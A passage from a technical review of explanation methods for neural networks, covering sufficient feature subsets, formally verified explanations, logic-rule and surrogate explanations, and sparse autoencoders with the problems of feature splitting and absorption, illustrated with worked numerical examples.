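| SST | 1.42 / 99.3 | 12.99 / 90.4 | 0.46 / 80.9 |
| Anchors | 8.98 / 97.5 | 20.88 / 86.5 | 20.29 / 88.9 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 / 97.6 | 60.70 / 92.4 | 78.97 / 90.9 |

On ImageNet, methods that returned larger subsets were always more faithful, but on digits the smallest subsets were the most faithful. SST follows the ImageNet pattern when its training changes, since raising ξ produces smaller but less faithful subsets. With ξ close to zero, the subsets settle at about half the input. Bassan, Eliav and Gur attribute this size to the 0.5 threshold and the random starting scores, so it is not evidence of which features the network needs.

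SST is hard to compare fairly with the other methods because it explains a different network. Its network was trained to resist changes to unselected pixels, so it may need few fixed pixels just because it is robust. For digits, SST selects about 11 of 784 pixels, but we can't tell how much these pixels contribute without knowing how often the prediction survives the same attack with no pixels fixed. SST also raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on digits but lowered it by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on ImageNet.

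The size of a sufficient subset also depends heavily on what replaces the other features. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained digit networks with random values in the unselected pixels, the subsets averaged about 5 pixels, compared with about 186 when they used zeros. The other methods' digit subsets preserved the prediction in 97% to 98% of cases under attack, but in only 16% to 46% when zeros replaced the rest of the image.

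The five-pixel explanations call for particular caution because SST trains selection and prediction together, and the part of the network that selects the pixels receives the whole image. L2X learned to encode digits under similar conditions, and high sufficiency on the network's own test doesn't rule out that SST does the same. An independent evaluator such as EVAL-X could check for this.

Text needed larger subsets. On film reviews, Anchors kept 1.1% of the input and preserved the prediction 39.6% of the time when mask symbols replaced the rest. SST kept 29.0% and preserved it 98.1% of the time. SIS, which needs no special training, kept 22.6% and preserved it 97.9% of the time. When the model had to judge whether pairs of sentences were logically consistent, SST kept 39% of the input and preserved the prediction 95.9% of the time, while SIS kept 12.7% and preserved it only 49.3% of the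 time. SST reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on both tasks.

### What verified explanations guarantee

An attack can fail to find a change that would alter the prediction even when one exists. Formal verification can rule out such changes by calculating limits on the network's output over a whole range of inputs. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues applied it to subsets from Anchors, they could verify that the subset was sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small photographs. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. The SST experiments used different networks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show that surviving an attack may be much weaker evidence of sufficiency than a proof.

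*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VERIX+, a method that returns a set of pixels from an image. If these pixels keep their values, the network's predicted class is guaranteed to stay the same under any combination of changes to the other pixels, as long as each changes by at most ε. In the experiments, ε was 5% of the brightness range for digits and 1% for traffic signs and small photographs.

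The set A is also irreducible if the verifier resolves every check. This means that if any one pixel in A were also free to change, some permitted combination of changes would alter the prediction. If a check is inconclusive, VERIX+ keeps the pixel, so the set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than those verified. Suppose a classifier computes 8x − 7.5 from the brightness x of one pixel and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. At x = 1 the result is 0.5, and lowering x by 5% still leaves 0.1. If the guarantee only covers changes of up to 5%, no pixel has to be fixed to keep the answer at "yes", so the verified explanation is the empty set. But the prediction depends entirely on that pixel, and turning it black would change the answer to "no".

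VERIX+ gets smaller explanations than its predecessor, VERIX, mainly by trying to free the least sensitive pixels first. On one traffic-sign network, this reduced the average explanation from 529 to 334 of 1,024 pixels. Both methods gave irreducible explanations with the same guarantee, so the shorter ones were no more certain to preserve the network's prediction.

The size of an explanation also depends on computing time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues speed up verification by merging neurons that behave similarly and separating them again when the simplified network is too coarse. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, their explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard search. Without a time limit, both methods would reach the same explanation.

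*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately doesn't make this safe, because two pixels may be harmless alone but change the prediction jointly. For each wrong class, FAME therefore calculates how much the right class's lead can shrink without changing the prediction, and the most that freeing each pixel could reduce that lead. In one example, the limits for two wrong classes are 10 and 20, and three pixels could reduce the leads by up to (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). FAME can free the first and third pixels, which together reduce the leads by at most 5 and 11. Freeing the second pixel as well could reduce the first lead by 12, over its limit of 10, so that pixel stays in the explanation.

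FAME's estimates are cautious, so the resulting set is certain to be sufficient over the same kind of small changes, but it may still contain unnecessary pixels that the estimates miss. A final run of VERIX+ can remove them. The table gives average set sizes in pixels, excluding images for which no pixel had to be fixed.

| Network | Pixels per image | VERIX+, as Wu and colleagues report | VERIX+, as run for FAME | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
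|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 180 | 280 | 224 |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 101 | 160 | 114 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 334 | 313 | 333 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 356 | 338 | 322 |

FAME gave smaller explanations than the researchers' own run of VERIX+ on three of the four networks. On digits, however, that run produced much larger explanations than Wu and colleagues had reported for VERIX+, and FAME's explanations were also larger than the reported ones. FAME's clearer advantage is that it can handle larger networks. On a deeper network for small photographs, where the exact method ran out of time or memory, FAME's full procedure left an average of 241 of 1,024 pixels out of the explanation. The explanation was still not concise, since it contained about three quarters of the image.

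Boumazouza and colleagues argue that verified explanations all have perfect fidelity, so a smaller one is strictly better. This holds if fidelity means only that the subset of features is sufficient for the prediction over the chosen range, but a shorter explanation can still omit features that a longer one includes.

An explanation's size can still be informative when the guarantee and the search stay the same. For one network that classifies digits, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. A classifier using explanation size and the network's confidence identified wrong predictions with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. A large verified explanation means that small changes to many pixels could alter the prediction, so it is evidence that the network's prediction is fragile,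 not that the explanation is unfaithful.

### Fragments that look meaningless

A sufficient subset may mean nothing to a person. The SIS subsets for ImageNet contained 0.15% of the input, or about 75 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. In text, input reduction repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same, and it can leave a fragment that no reader would find convincing. Researchers call a model's confidence in such fragments overinterpretation.

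If the model gives the same prediction for the fragment, the explanation is right about that behaviour, and the fragment looks strange because of how the model behaves. The fragment may show that the model responds to patterns people overlook. It is less useful for predicting what the model will do with the next input, since a reader can't tell what the pattern is.

The fragment may not account for the prediction on the full input because, as with deletion tests, the network may be reacting to the unusual background. In Bassan, Eliav and Gur's explanations of a negative film review, the selected words depended on what replaced the rest. When mask symbols replaced the other words, a selection that included "off" and "Don't" was enough to keep the prediction negative. When random words replaced them, the selection included longer phrases such as "really hard", probably because random words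 can push the prediction towards positive.

### Minimal graph explanations with zero faithfulness

Some models classify graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Self-explaining versions select part of the graph and base their prediction on it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for an idealised model with perfect accuracy, the usual training objectives favour "trivial explanations", the smallest parts of the graph that produce the same prediction as the whole graph.

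The smallest part of an input that is enough for the prediction may not distinguish between models. One classifier might answer "yes" if a graph has any edge, and another might answer "yes" only if every node has an edge. Both answer "yes" for a triangle, and a single edge with its two nodes is a trivial explanation for both because it is enough to produce the same answer. But adding back the third node without its edges changes the second classifier's answer to "no". A stricter definition requires the prediction to hold whichever other parts of the original graph are added back. Under that definition, explaining the second classifier's answer takes two edges, enough to connect all three nodes.

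Trivial explanations do meet the stricter definition when a classifier says "yes" because some pattern is present, such as a particular ring of atoms in a molecule. Adding more of the graph can't remove the pattern. Even so, they can get the lowest possible score for faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues combine two scores,

sufficiency = e^(−p) and necessity = 1 − e^(−q),

where p is the chance that altering the rest of the graph changes the prediction and q is the chance that altering the explanation does. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if either score is zero.

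For the any-edge classifier, one edge of the triangle has a sufficiency of 1, because the answer stays "yes" whatever happens to the other edges. Its necessity is 0, because removing it leaves two edges that are each enough for a "yes". Its faithfulness is therefore 0, even though the edge is a correct and minimal sufficient reason.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation's necessity is above zero only if the explanation overlaps with every irreducible reason that meets the stricter definition. In the fire alarm example, {smoke, heat} overlaps with both of the other reasons, and switching off those two sensors would silence the alarm. In the triangle example, each edge is a separate reason, so only an explanation containing all three edges can score above zero.

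## Short logical rules and simple models that imitate the original

A sufficient subset explains one prediction, while a rule or simplified model makes predictions for many inputs. Its outputs may closely match the original model's because it describes that model well, or because researchers trained the original model so that a short explanation would fit it.

### From relevance weights to a formula

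*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) introduces a network that produces a logical formula for each class along with its predictions. Its inputs are concepts, which are named features such as "black wing", with values between 0 and 1. If the raw input is an image, another network estimates the concepts first.

1. Add up the absolute values of the weights that lead from each concept into the first layer. The total, γ, is the concept's relevance.
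2. Turn the relevances into shares with a softmax, so that concept j gets a share proportional to exp(γⱼ/τ), where τ is the temperature.
3. Divide every share by the largest one, and multiply each concept's value by the result before it enters the first layer.
4. During training, add the entropy of the shares, multiplied by a constant λ, to the prediction error.
5. After training, round the concept values and the network's outputs to 0 or 1. Drop every concept whose rescaled share is below 0.5.
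6. Run the network on a set of examples and list the remaining concept values next to its outputs. This list is the truth table.
7. Turn each row with a "yes" into a set of conditions joined by "and", and join the rows with "or". Start with the rows that cover the most examples, and add more as long as the formula becomes more accurate on validation data.

Suppose a network uses three concepts, stripes, hooves and grass, to decide whether a photograph shows a zebra. For simplicity, its first layer is a single unit with weights of 3, 2.8 and 1, and the output is "yes" when the unit's value is above zero. The temperature is 1.

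| | Stripes | Hooves | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance γ | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Share | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Rescaled share | 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Kept in the formula | yes | yes | no |
| Amount added to the score if present | 3 | 2.29 | 0.14 |

The shares have an entropy of 0.89 nats, out of a maximum of 1.10. The unit adds up the amounts in the last row and subtracts a constant. The next table gives the score for every combination of concepts in two versions of the network, which differ only in that constant.

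| Stripes | Hooves | Constant 4, no grass | Constant 4, grass | Constant 5.35, no grass | Constant 5.35, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.29 | 1.43 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.86 | −2.35 | −2.21 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.71 | −1.57 | −3.06 | −2.92 |
| 0 | 0 | −4.00 | −3.86 | −5.35 | −5.21 |

Both versions produce the formula "stripes and hooves". When the constant is 4, the formula matches the network on all eight combinations. When it is 5.35, the network recognises a zebra only on grass. The method has dropped grass, so the truth table contains contradictory rows for striped animals with hooves. The formula uses the rows with a "yes", so it is wrong about every zebra photographed without grass.

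Rounding can cause errors too. If the constant is 4 and a photograph without grass has values of 0.6 for both stripes and hooves, the network's score is −0.82 and its output is "no". The formula gives "yes", because both values round up to 1.

Dropping a concept from the formula shortens the explanation whether or not the network uses that concept. The entropy penalty, by contrast, acts on the network during training. If training reduced the weight on grass to zero, the entropy of the shares would fall from 0.89 to 0.79 nats. The network would no longer respond to grass, so the formula could leave it out without losing anything.

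### Whether the rule fits the network, and why

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients will recover, deciding whether countries are electoral democracies, sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, and identifying 200 species of bird. In the table, fidelity is how often the formulas agree with the network on held-out examples. The F1 score compares the formulas with the true classes, combining the share of their positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases they find. All figures except the lengths are percentages.

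| Task | Network's accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy | Fidelity of the formulas | F1 score of the formulas | Terms per formula | Terms from a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 3.5 | 66.6 |
| Democracies | 94.5 | 94.5 | 90.9 | 89.9 | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| Odd or even | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| Bird species | 93.0 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 95.2 | 3.7 | 45.9 |

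On three of the tasks, the formulas had only three or four terms. They still matched the network in more than 90% of cases on the democracy and bird tasks, but on the intensive care task, a doctor who used the formula to predict the network's output would be wrong for about one patient in five.

The digit formula is long because of its format. Each of the five odd digits needs a row with one term for that digit and nine terms ruling out the others, which makes 50 terms in total. If every image shows exactly one digit, the five-term formula "one, three, five, seven or nine" is equivalent.

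The last step of the method also limits what we can learn about the network from the formula. Barbiero and colleagues measure a formula's accuracy against the true classes, so the search for rows favours formulas that classify the data correctly. A row that captures one of the network's systematic mistakes would lower this accuracy, so the search would tend to leave it out.

High fidelity is evidence that a formula matches this network's outputs, but not that the entropy penalty made the network simpler. Experiments on the penalty's effect had mixed results. The best support for a simplifying effect comes from a small test with four features and eight training rows, in which one class depends only on the first two features. With a standard penalty on the absolute weights, the irrelevant third feature had a rescaled share of about 0.99 for that class. With the entropy penalty, the shares of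 irrelevant features shrank towards zero.

On the democracy data, a stronger penalty didn't consistently shorten the formulas. Barbiero and colleagues raised the penalty, λ, from 0.000001 to 0.001 at three temperatures. Averaged over the temperatures, the formulas had 2.5, 2.3, 2.7 and 2.0 terms as λ rose. One setting matched the main experiment but gave an average of 1.6 terms instead of 3.1, so repeating a run could change the length as much as changing the penalty did. None of the runs had a penalty of zero. The softmax, the cut-off at 0.5 and the selection of rows may account for much of the formulas' brevity.

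The formulas also varied between training runs. On the democracy data, the concepts they used were 46% similar across five runs, compared with 72% for decision trees. Even a formula with high fidelity to one network may therefore not describe another network trained for the same task.

### Choosing between error and complexity

The entropy network is trained to be explainable. A surrogate can imitate a model that already exists, and researchers usually find one by minimising

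disagreement with the model + penalty × complexity of the surrogate.

TERP and LIME both explain a model by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. TERP measures the surrogate's complexity by entropy. LIME, which is widely used, fits a linear model to the original's outputs on altered copies of one input, giving more weight to copies close to that input. With either method, allowing more complexity can't worsen the best possible fit if the simpler surrogates remain available.

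A search may not find the best surrogate, and simplifying the problem can then improve the result. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on people's preferences among recipes from an Italian cooking website. They then used the program ILASP to learn rules that rank recipes as the networks do. The rules assign penalties to a recipe's features, and the recipe with the lower total ranks higher. For instance, if slow cooking has a penalty of 2 and fish has a penalty of 1, a quick fish dish ranks above a slow vegetable stew.

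ILASP's running time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so Fossemò and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces many related features with a few combined ones. They report that this increased fidelity and cut running time even in the worst cases. The improvement came from simplifying the search problem, so it isn't evidence that shorter rules are more faithful.

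A longer rule can also reveal less about a model than a shorter one. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) consider a lender that must explain its refusals but wants to keep its model secret. If the model refuses anyone with an income below $5,000, the lender can tell a refused 19-year-old that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with an income below $5,000. The model refuses everyone who fits this description, so Zhong and colleagues count the explanation as completely faithful. They search for extra conditions that make an explanation cover as few people as possible.

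They point out that the lender could have split its rule in two, one part for people up to 20 and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The applicant may still conclude that age mattered. The shorter explanation is better here because it covers more people without making any errors. Removing the income condition instead would make the rule just as short, but wrong about every young applicant with a higher income.

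### Accurate on average, unreliable where it applies

A surrogate with a low average error can still perform poorly on the inputs that matter most to the reader. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study this problem for sparse linear explanations, which give weights to at most k yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1. Weights give more information than a subset of features alone. In their example of a loan with an 8% interest rate, a low debt ratio takes 3 points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11.

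An explanation w of a model f at an input x can be judged by two errors. Both are averages over neighbours z, which are copies of x with some features flipped at random.

- The fidelity error is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all neighbours, where w·z is the explanation's prediction for z.
- The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those neighbours for which w·z = w·x. If f gives yes-or-no answers, this is the share of those neighbours for which the model's answer differs from its answer for x.

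The relevance error is closer to what a reader wants to know, because someone who is told that two features explain a decision will expect the same decision in other cases with the same values for those features.

Suppose a model predicts whether a lock will open. It outputs +1 (open) if three switches are all up and −1 (shut) otherwise. The input being explained has all three switches up, and its neighbours are the eight possible combinations of switches, all equally likely. The two explanations below have two coefficients each, including the constant.

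| Explanation | Prediction for the input | Fidelity error | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 + 0.25 × switch 1 | −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 × switch 1 + 0.5 × switch 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The explanation that uses only switch 1 has the lowest fidelity error possible with two coefficients. It predicts "shut" for all eight combinations, which is right for seven but wrong for the one it is meant to explain. The lock stays shut in three of the four combinations with switch 1 up.

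Koriche and colleagues avoid this through what they call anchoring, which requires the explanation to match the model's output exactly at the input, so that w·x = f(x). The explanation that uses switches 1 and 2 has the lowest fidelity error of any anchored explanation with two coefficients. It omits switch 3, so it is still wrong for half the combinations it picks out, but its fidelity error now reflects this.

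Anchoring also makes it possible to limit the relevance error. Every neighbour with w·z = w·x gets the same prediction from the explanation, and under anchoring that prediction is f(x). On those neighbours, the explanation's fidelity error is therefore the same as its relevance error. If they make up a share P of all neighbours, the total fidelity error is at least P times the relevance error. The group includes every neighbour that matches x on the selected features, so P is at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, where a higher σ means that fewer features are flipped. It follows that

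relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

In the lock example, σ is 0 and k is 2, so the factor is 4. The explanation without anchoring has a relevance error of 0.75, which exceeds the limit of 0.38 (four times its fidelity error). Under the guarantee, a low fidelity error ensures a low relevance error, but an explanation with a high fidelity error may still be reliable on the neighbours it picks out.

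Minimising the relevance error directly is intractable in general for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error among anchored explanations. They compared LIME with two solvers, one exact and one approximate but faster, on neural networks for 16 datasets, using ten inputs from each. Every explanation had five nonzero coefficients, and each neighbour had about 27% of its features flipped.

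In all 160 cases, LIME's explanation failed to reproduce the model's output at the input being explained. LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the anchored explanations, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On a dataset with 149 features, LIME had a fidelity error of 0.190 and a relevance error of 0.405, while the exact solver's anchored explanations had errors of 0.227 and 0.225. Even these were wrong about more than a fifth of the neighbours they picked out. Unlike verified subsets of pixels, anchored explanations come with an estimated error rate, not a guarantee that holds for every input.

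On four of the datasets, Koriche and colleagues also varied the number of coefficients from one to eight. The relevance error of the anchored explanations fell steadily as the number rose. LIME's error was higher at every size, and on data about criminal reoffending it didn't fall steadily. With eight coefficients, it was about four times the exact solver's error. On all four datasets, the anchored explanations did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

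Longer explanations are more reliable here partly because they may apply to fewer cases. A one-feature explanation covers at least 73% of neighbours at this setting, but an eight-feature explanation may cover as few as 8%.

### Simplified models on new kinds of data

Average fidelity may also not hold when the data change. Barbiero and colleagues' fidelity figures don't show how well the formulas would match the networks on unfamiliar kinds of input. They label the figures "out-of-distribution", but the test cases come from cross-validation on the same datasets.

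In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a model behave like the original. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on code completion and on strings of nested brackets. They then simplified the networks' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or by grouping similar values together. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on new kinds of data, such as brackets nested more deeply.

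Bracket matching is a useful test because a shortcut can work perfectly up to a certain nesting depth. Suppose a model keeps track of every open bracket, and a simplified version keeps track of only the three most recent. The two agree on all strings nested up to three deep, so tests on those strings can't reveal the difference. On a string nested four deep, the simplified version loses track of the outermost bracket and can't predict its closing bracket.

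In some of Friedman and colleagues' experiments, the simplified version of the model handled new data better than the original. It was still unfaithful, because anyone using it to predict the original's behaviour would have missed the original's failures. This matters for safety testing, where people may use an explanation to predict what a model will do in untested situations.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

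Unlike importance scores, rules and surrogate models produce predictions that researchers can check. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) therefore turn other explanations into predictors and measure how well these reproduce the model's outputs on new data.

The simplest explanation the researchers consider is the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read each feature's effect from its curve and add the effects to the model's average output. SHAP and LIME give separate scores for each case, so the researchers average the scores of cases with similar feature values to get a curve. They fit only the overall level, so that a flexible predictor can't make up for a poor explanation.

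The score, R², is the share of the variation in the model's output that is explained by a predictor rebuilt by adding up partial dependence curves. Selbæk and Hammer prove that these curves give the best possible additive predictor when features are independent, but adding up curves can't capture interactions between features. If f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and the features are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the curves recover 2x₁ and x₂ but not the product, and R² is 5/6. A model that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two such features is +1 would have flat curves and a score of 0, although a four-row truth table describes it perfectly.

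On 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP had the highest average R² at 0.80, compared with 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. Accumulated local effects is a variant of partial dependence that avoids unrealistic combinations of features. LIME scored low largely because its curves were on the wrong scale, and its score rose to 0.76 when the researchers multiplied each curve by a fitted constant.

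A control experiment gives reason for caution about the rescaled scores. Selbæk and Hammer built curves directly from the model's predictions by averaging them over cases with similar values of each feature. After rescaling, a predictor based on these curves scored 0.78, compared with 0.82 for SHAP, so most of SHAP's rescaled score can be achieved without an explanation method.

They also tested the measures researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations on purpose, by adding random noise to the curves or shuffling each curve's values, and checked whether each measure ranked the intact version higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. The noise levels are relative to the spread of each curve's values, and the average also includes a third noise level, between the two in the table.

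| Measure | Noise, half the spread | Noise, twice the spread | Shuffled values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rebuilt predictions (R²) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Gini index | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Entropy | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

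Entropy and the Gini index did worse than guessing at every level, because the damaged explanations were usually more concentrated. When a model relies equally on its features, as f = x₁ + x₂ does, any error that makes their scores unequal in size lowers the entropy.

The result depends on the kind of damage. Selbæk and Hammer scaled the noise to each curve, so features with flat curves received almost none. Adding the same amount of noise to every feature, including many irrelevant ones, could have raised the entropy, as scattered spurious scores do in an image map.

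They also tested whether, among methods explaining the same model, those with more concentrated explanations were more faithful. Within each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, they ranked the four methods by entropy and by how well their rebuilt predictors matched the model. The average rank correlation was 0.003 (95% interval −0.033 to 0.038). With the Gini index instead of entropy, it was 0.012, also indistinguishable from zero.

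## Sparse and short descriptions of a network's internals

A surrogate can match a network's outputs without following the steps that produce them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe those steps. They also prefer short descriptions, but they can check them against the numbers inside the network as well as its outputs.

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The language model GPT-2, for example, represents each token by 768 activations per layer. A single activation often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers usually look for directions, which are particular combinations of all 768 numbers. If the network represents a concept by a direction, they call that concept a feature. The activations for "Canada" might be the sum of the directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". Because few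 features are present at once, a network can represent more features than it has activations, which researchers call superposition. A circuit is a set of parts and connections in a network that carries out a particular behaviour.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by the matching direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. One common version, which *Position* (2025) describes, learns by minimising

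‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity in z. The entries of z are called latents to distinguish them from the network's own features, which they may not match. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token, and some newer versions set L0 directly.

L0, the number of active latents, is only a rough measure of a description's length, because identifying each active latent takes more bits in a larger dictionary. Suppose it takes 7 bits to record how strongly a latent is active. With 1,024 latents in the dictionary, identifying each active one takes another 10 bits, so a description with 20 active latents takes 340 bits. With 1,048,576 latents, identifying each takes 20 bits, so a sparser description with 15 active latents is longer, at 405 bits.

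### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity. They imagine sending a network's activations in two parts, the latents for each token and the decoder that turns latents back into activations. The decoder is sent only once, so for a large enough dataset the latents take up nearly all the bits. Among autoencoders whose reconstruction error is within a fixed tolerance, they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits.

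For a dictionary of D latents and B bits of precision, their approximate upper limit on the bits per token is

L0 × (B + log₂ D).

They use this to compare three descriptions of GPT-2's activations, with B set to 7.

| Description | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
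| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The last figure, 13,993 bits, seems to be a mistake. Naming one of 50,257¹²⁸ entries takes 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 to this, which gives 2,006, but 13,993 is 7 times 1,999. With the corrected figure, the sparsest description still takes more bits than the autoencoder's, but the gap is much smaller, and it takes fewer bits than the raw activations. The stronger objection to the sparsest description is the size of its decoder, which would need an entry for every possible text and isn't counted in the bits per token. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

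Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error and computed the description length of each. Narrow autoencoders with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while very wide, sparse ones learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder between these extremes had the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could be reused in several digits.

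Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but the autoencoders in this experiment described the images, not the activations of a network trained to recognise them. The result supports the idea that description length picks out reusable parts, but provides no evidence that a network uses those parts.

### Features that make sense separately

A compressed computer file is short but unreadable, because no part of it means anything without the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require "independent additivity", which means that explaining several features together should amount to explaining each one separately and adding up the explanations. Otherwise, a reader of a dictionary with 25,000 latents might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of latents. A decoder that only adds directions together meets the requirement.

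Minimising description length can also limit feature splitting, in which an autoencoder replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B are each present 20% of the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version is always sparser, because "both" takes one active latent instead of two. Here it lowers L0 from 0.40 to 0.36. But if each latent is coded separately at its entropy, the description grows from 1.44 to 1.51 bits.

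The preference reverses if A and B usually occur together. If both are present 18% of the time and each occurs alone 2% of the time, the three-latent version takes 0.96 bits and the two-latent version still takes 1.44. Yet the network may represent A and B the same way in both cases. Description length depends on how often features occur in the data, so researchers who ran the same network on different texts could find different features.

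Splitting can also produce latents that no one can interpret. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes autoencoders that split one yes-or-no attribute into ten or more latents, each active on a small group of examples with no clear meaning. Similar latents appeared with different random seeds and training data, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. The paper points out that the attribute, though natural to people, may not belong to the best sparse description of the network's internal states.

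### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also make a latent's apparent meaning false. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. In one autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a different latent that responds to variants of that word was active instead.

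The network still represented the first letter of "short", since a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could detect it. The "short" latent's direction was slightly aligned with the probe's, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This was about a fifth of latent 6510's alignment, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the network's ability to name the first letter, but removing only the part not aligned with the probe had no significant effect, so this word-specific latent had absorbed the general "starts with S" feature.

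Because "short" always starts with S, an autoencoder can build the S direction into its "short" latent and leave the general S latent off. This absorption gives exactly the same reconstruction as activating both latents, but with one fewer active. Chanin and colleagues prove that, for two such features, the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases while the reconstruction stays perfect.

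They confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present. The general feature was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%. The table applies the description-length account to those figures, treating each feature as either on or off.

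| Way of describing the two features | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| General latent active whenever its feature is present | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Absorption | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Specific latent sent only when the general one is active | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Counting bits instead of active latents doesn't prevent absorption if each latent has its own code, because the description with absorption is still shorter. Only the last row, which uses a hierarchical code of the kind Ayonrinde and colleagues propose, does better. This code saves bits by not encoding the specific feature when the general one is absent. The shortest description is the right one only if the code reflects how the features are related.

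Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained on two other models. They counted a case only when the probe detected the letter, all the first-letter latents were off, and removing one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than removing any of the rest. This test misses partial absorption, in which a first-letter latent stays on but weakly, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. The evidence covers only spelling, but the proof applies to any pair of features in which one implies the other.

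An autoencoder with absorption can still reconstruct the activations perfectly, using a decoder that only adds directions together. The error arises when someone labels latent 6510 "starts with S" and assumes it fires on every word that does. Someone monitoring a latent labelled "deception" could miss cases of deception for the same reason.

### Too few active latents

Correlated features can also distort a sparse description when neither implies the other. Suppose a network represents "French" and "poetry" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Both are present in 40% of texts, neither in another 40%, and each alone in 10%. An autoencoder that has one latent for each feature, but can activate only one at a time, makes a squared error of 1 whenever both are present, or 0.40 on average. Turning each latent 30 degrees towards the other lowers the average error to 0.10, but each latent then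 represents a mixture of the two concepts.

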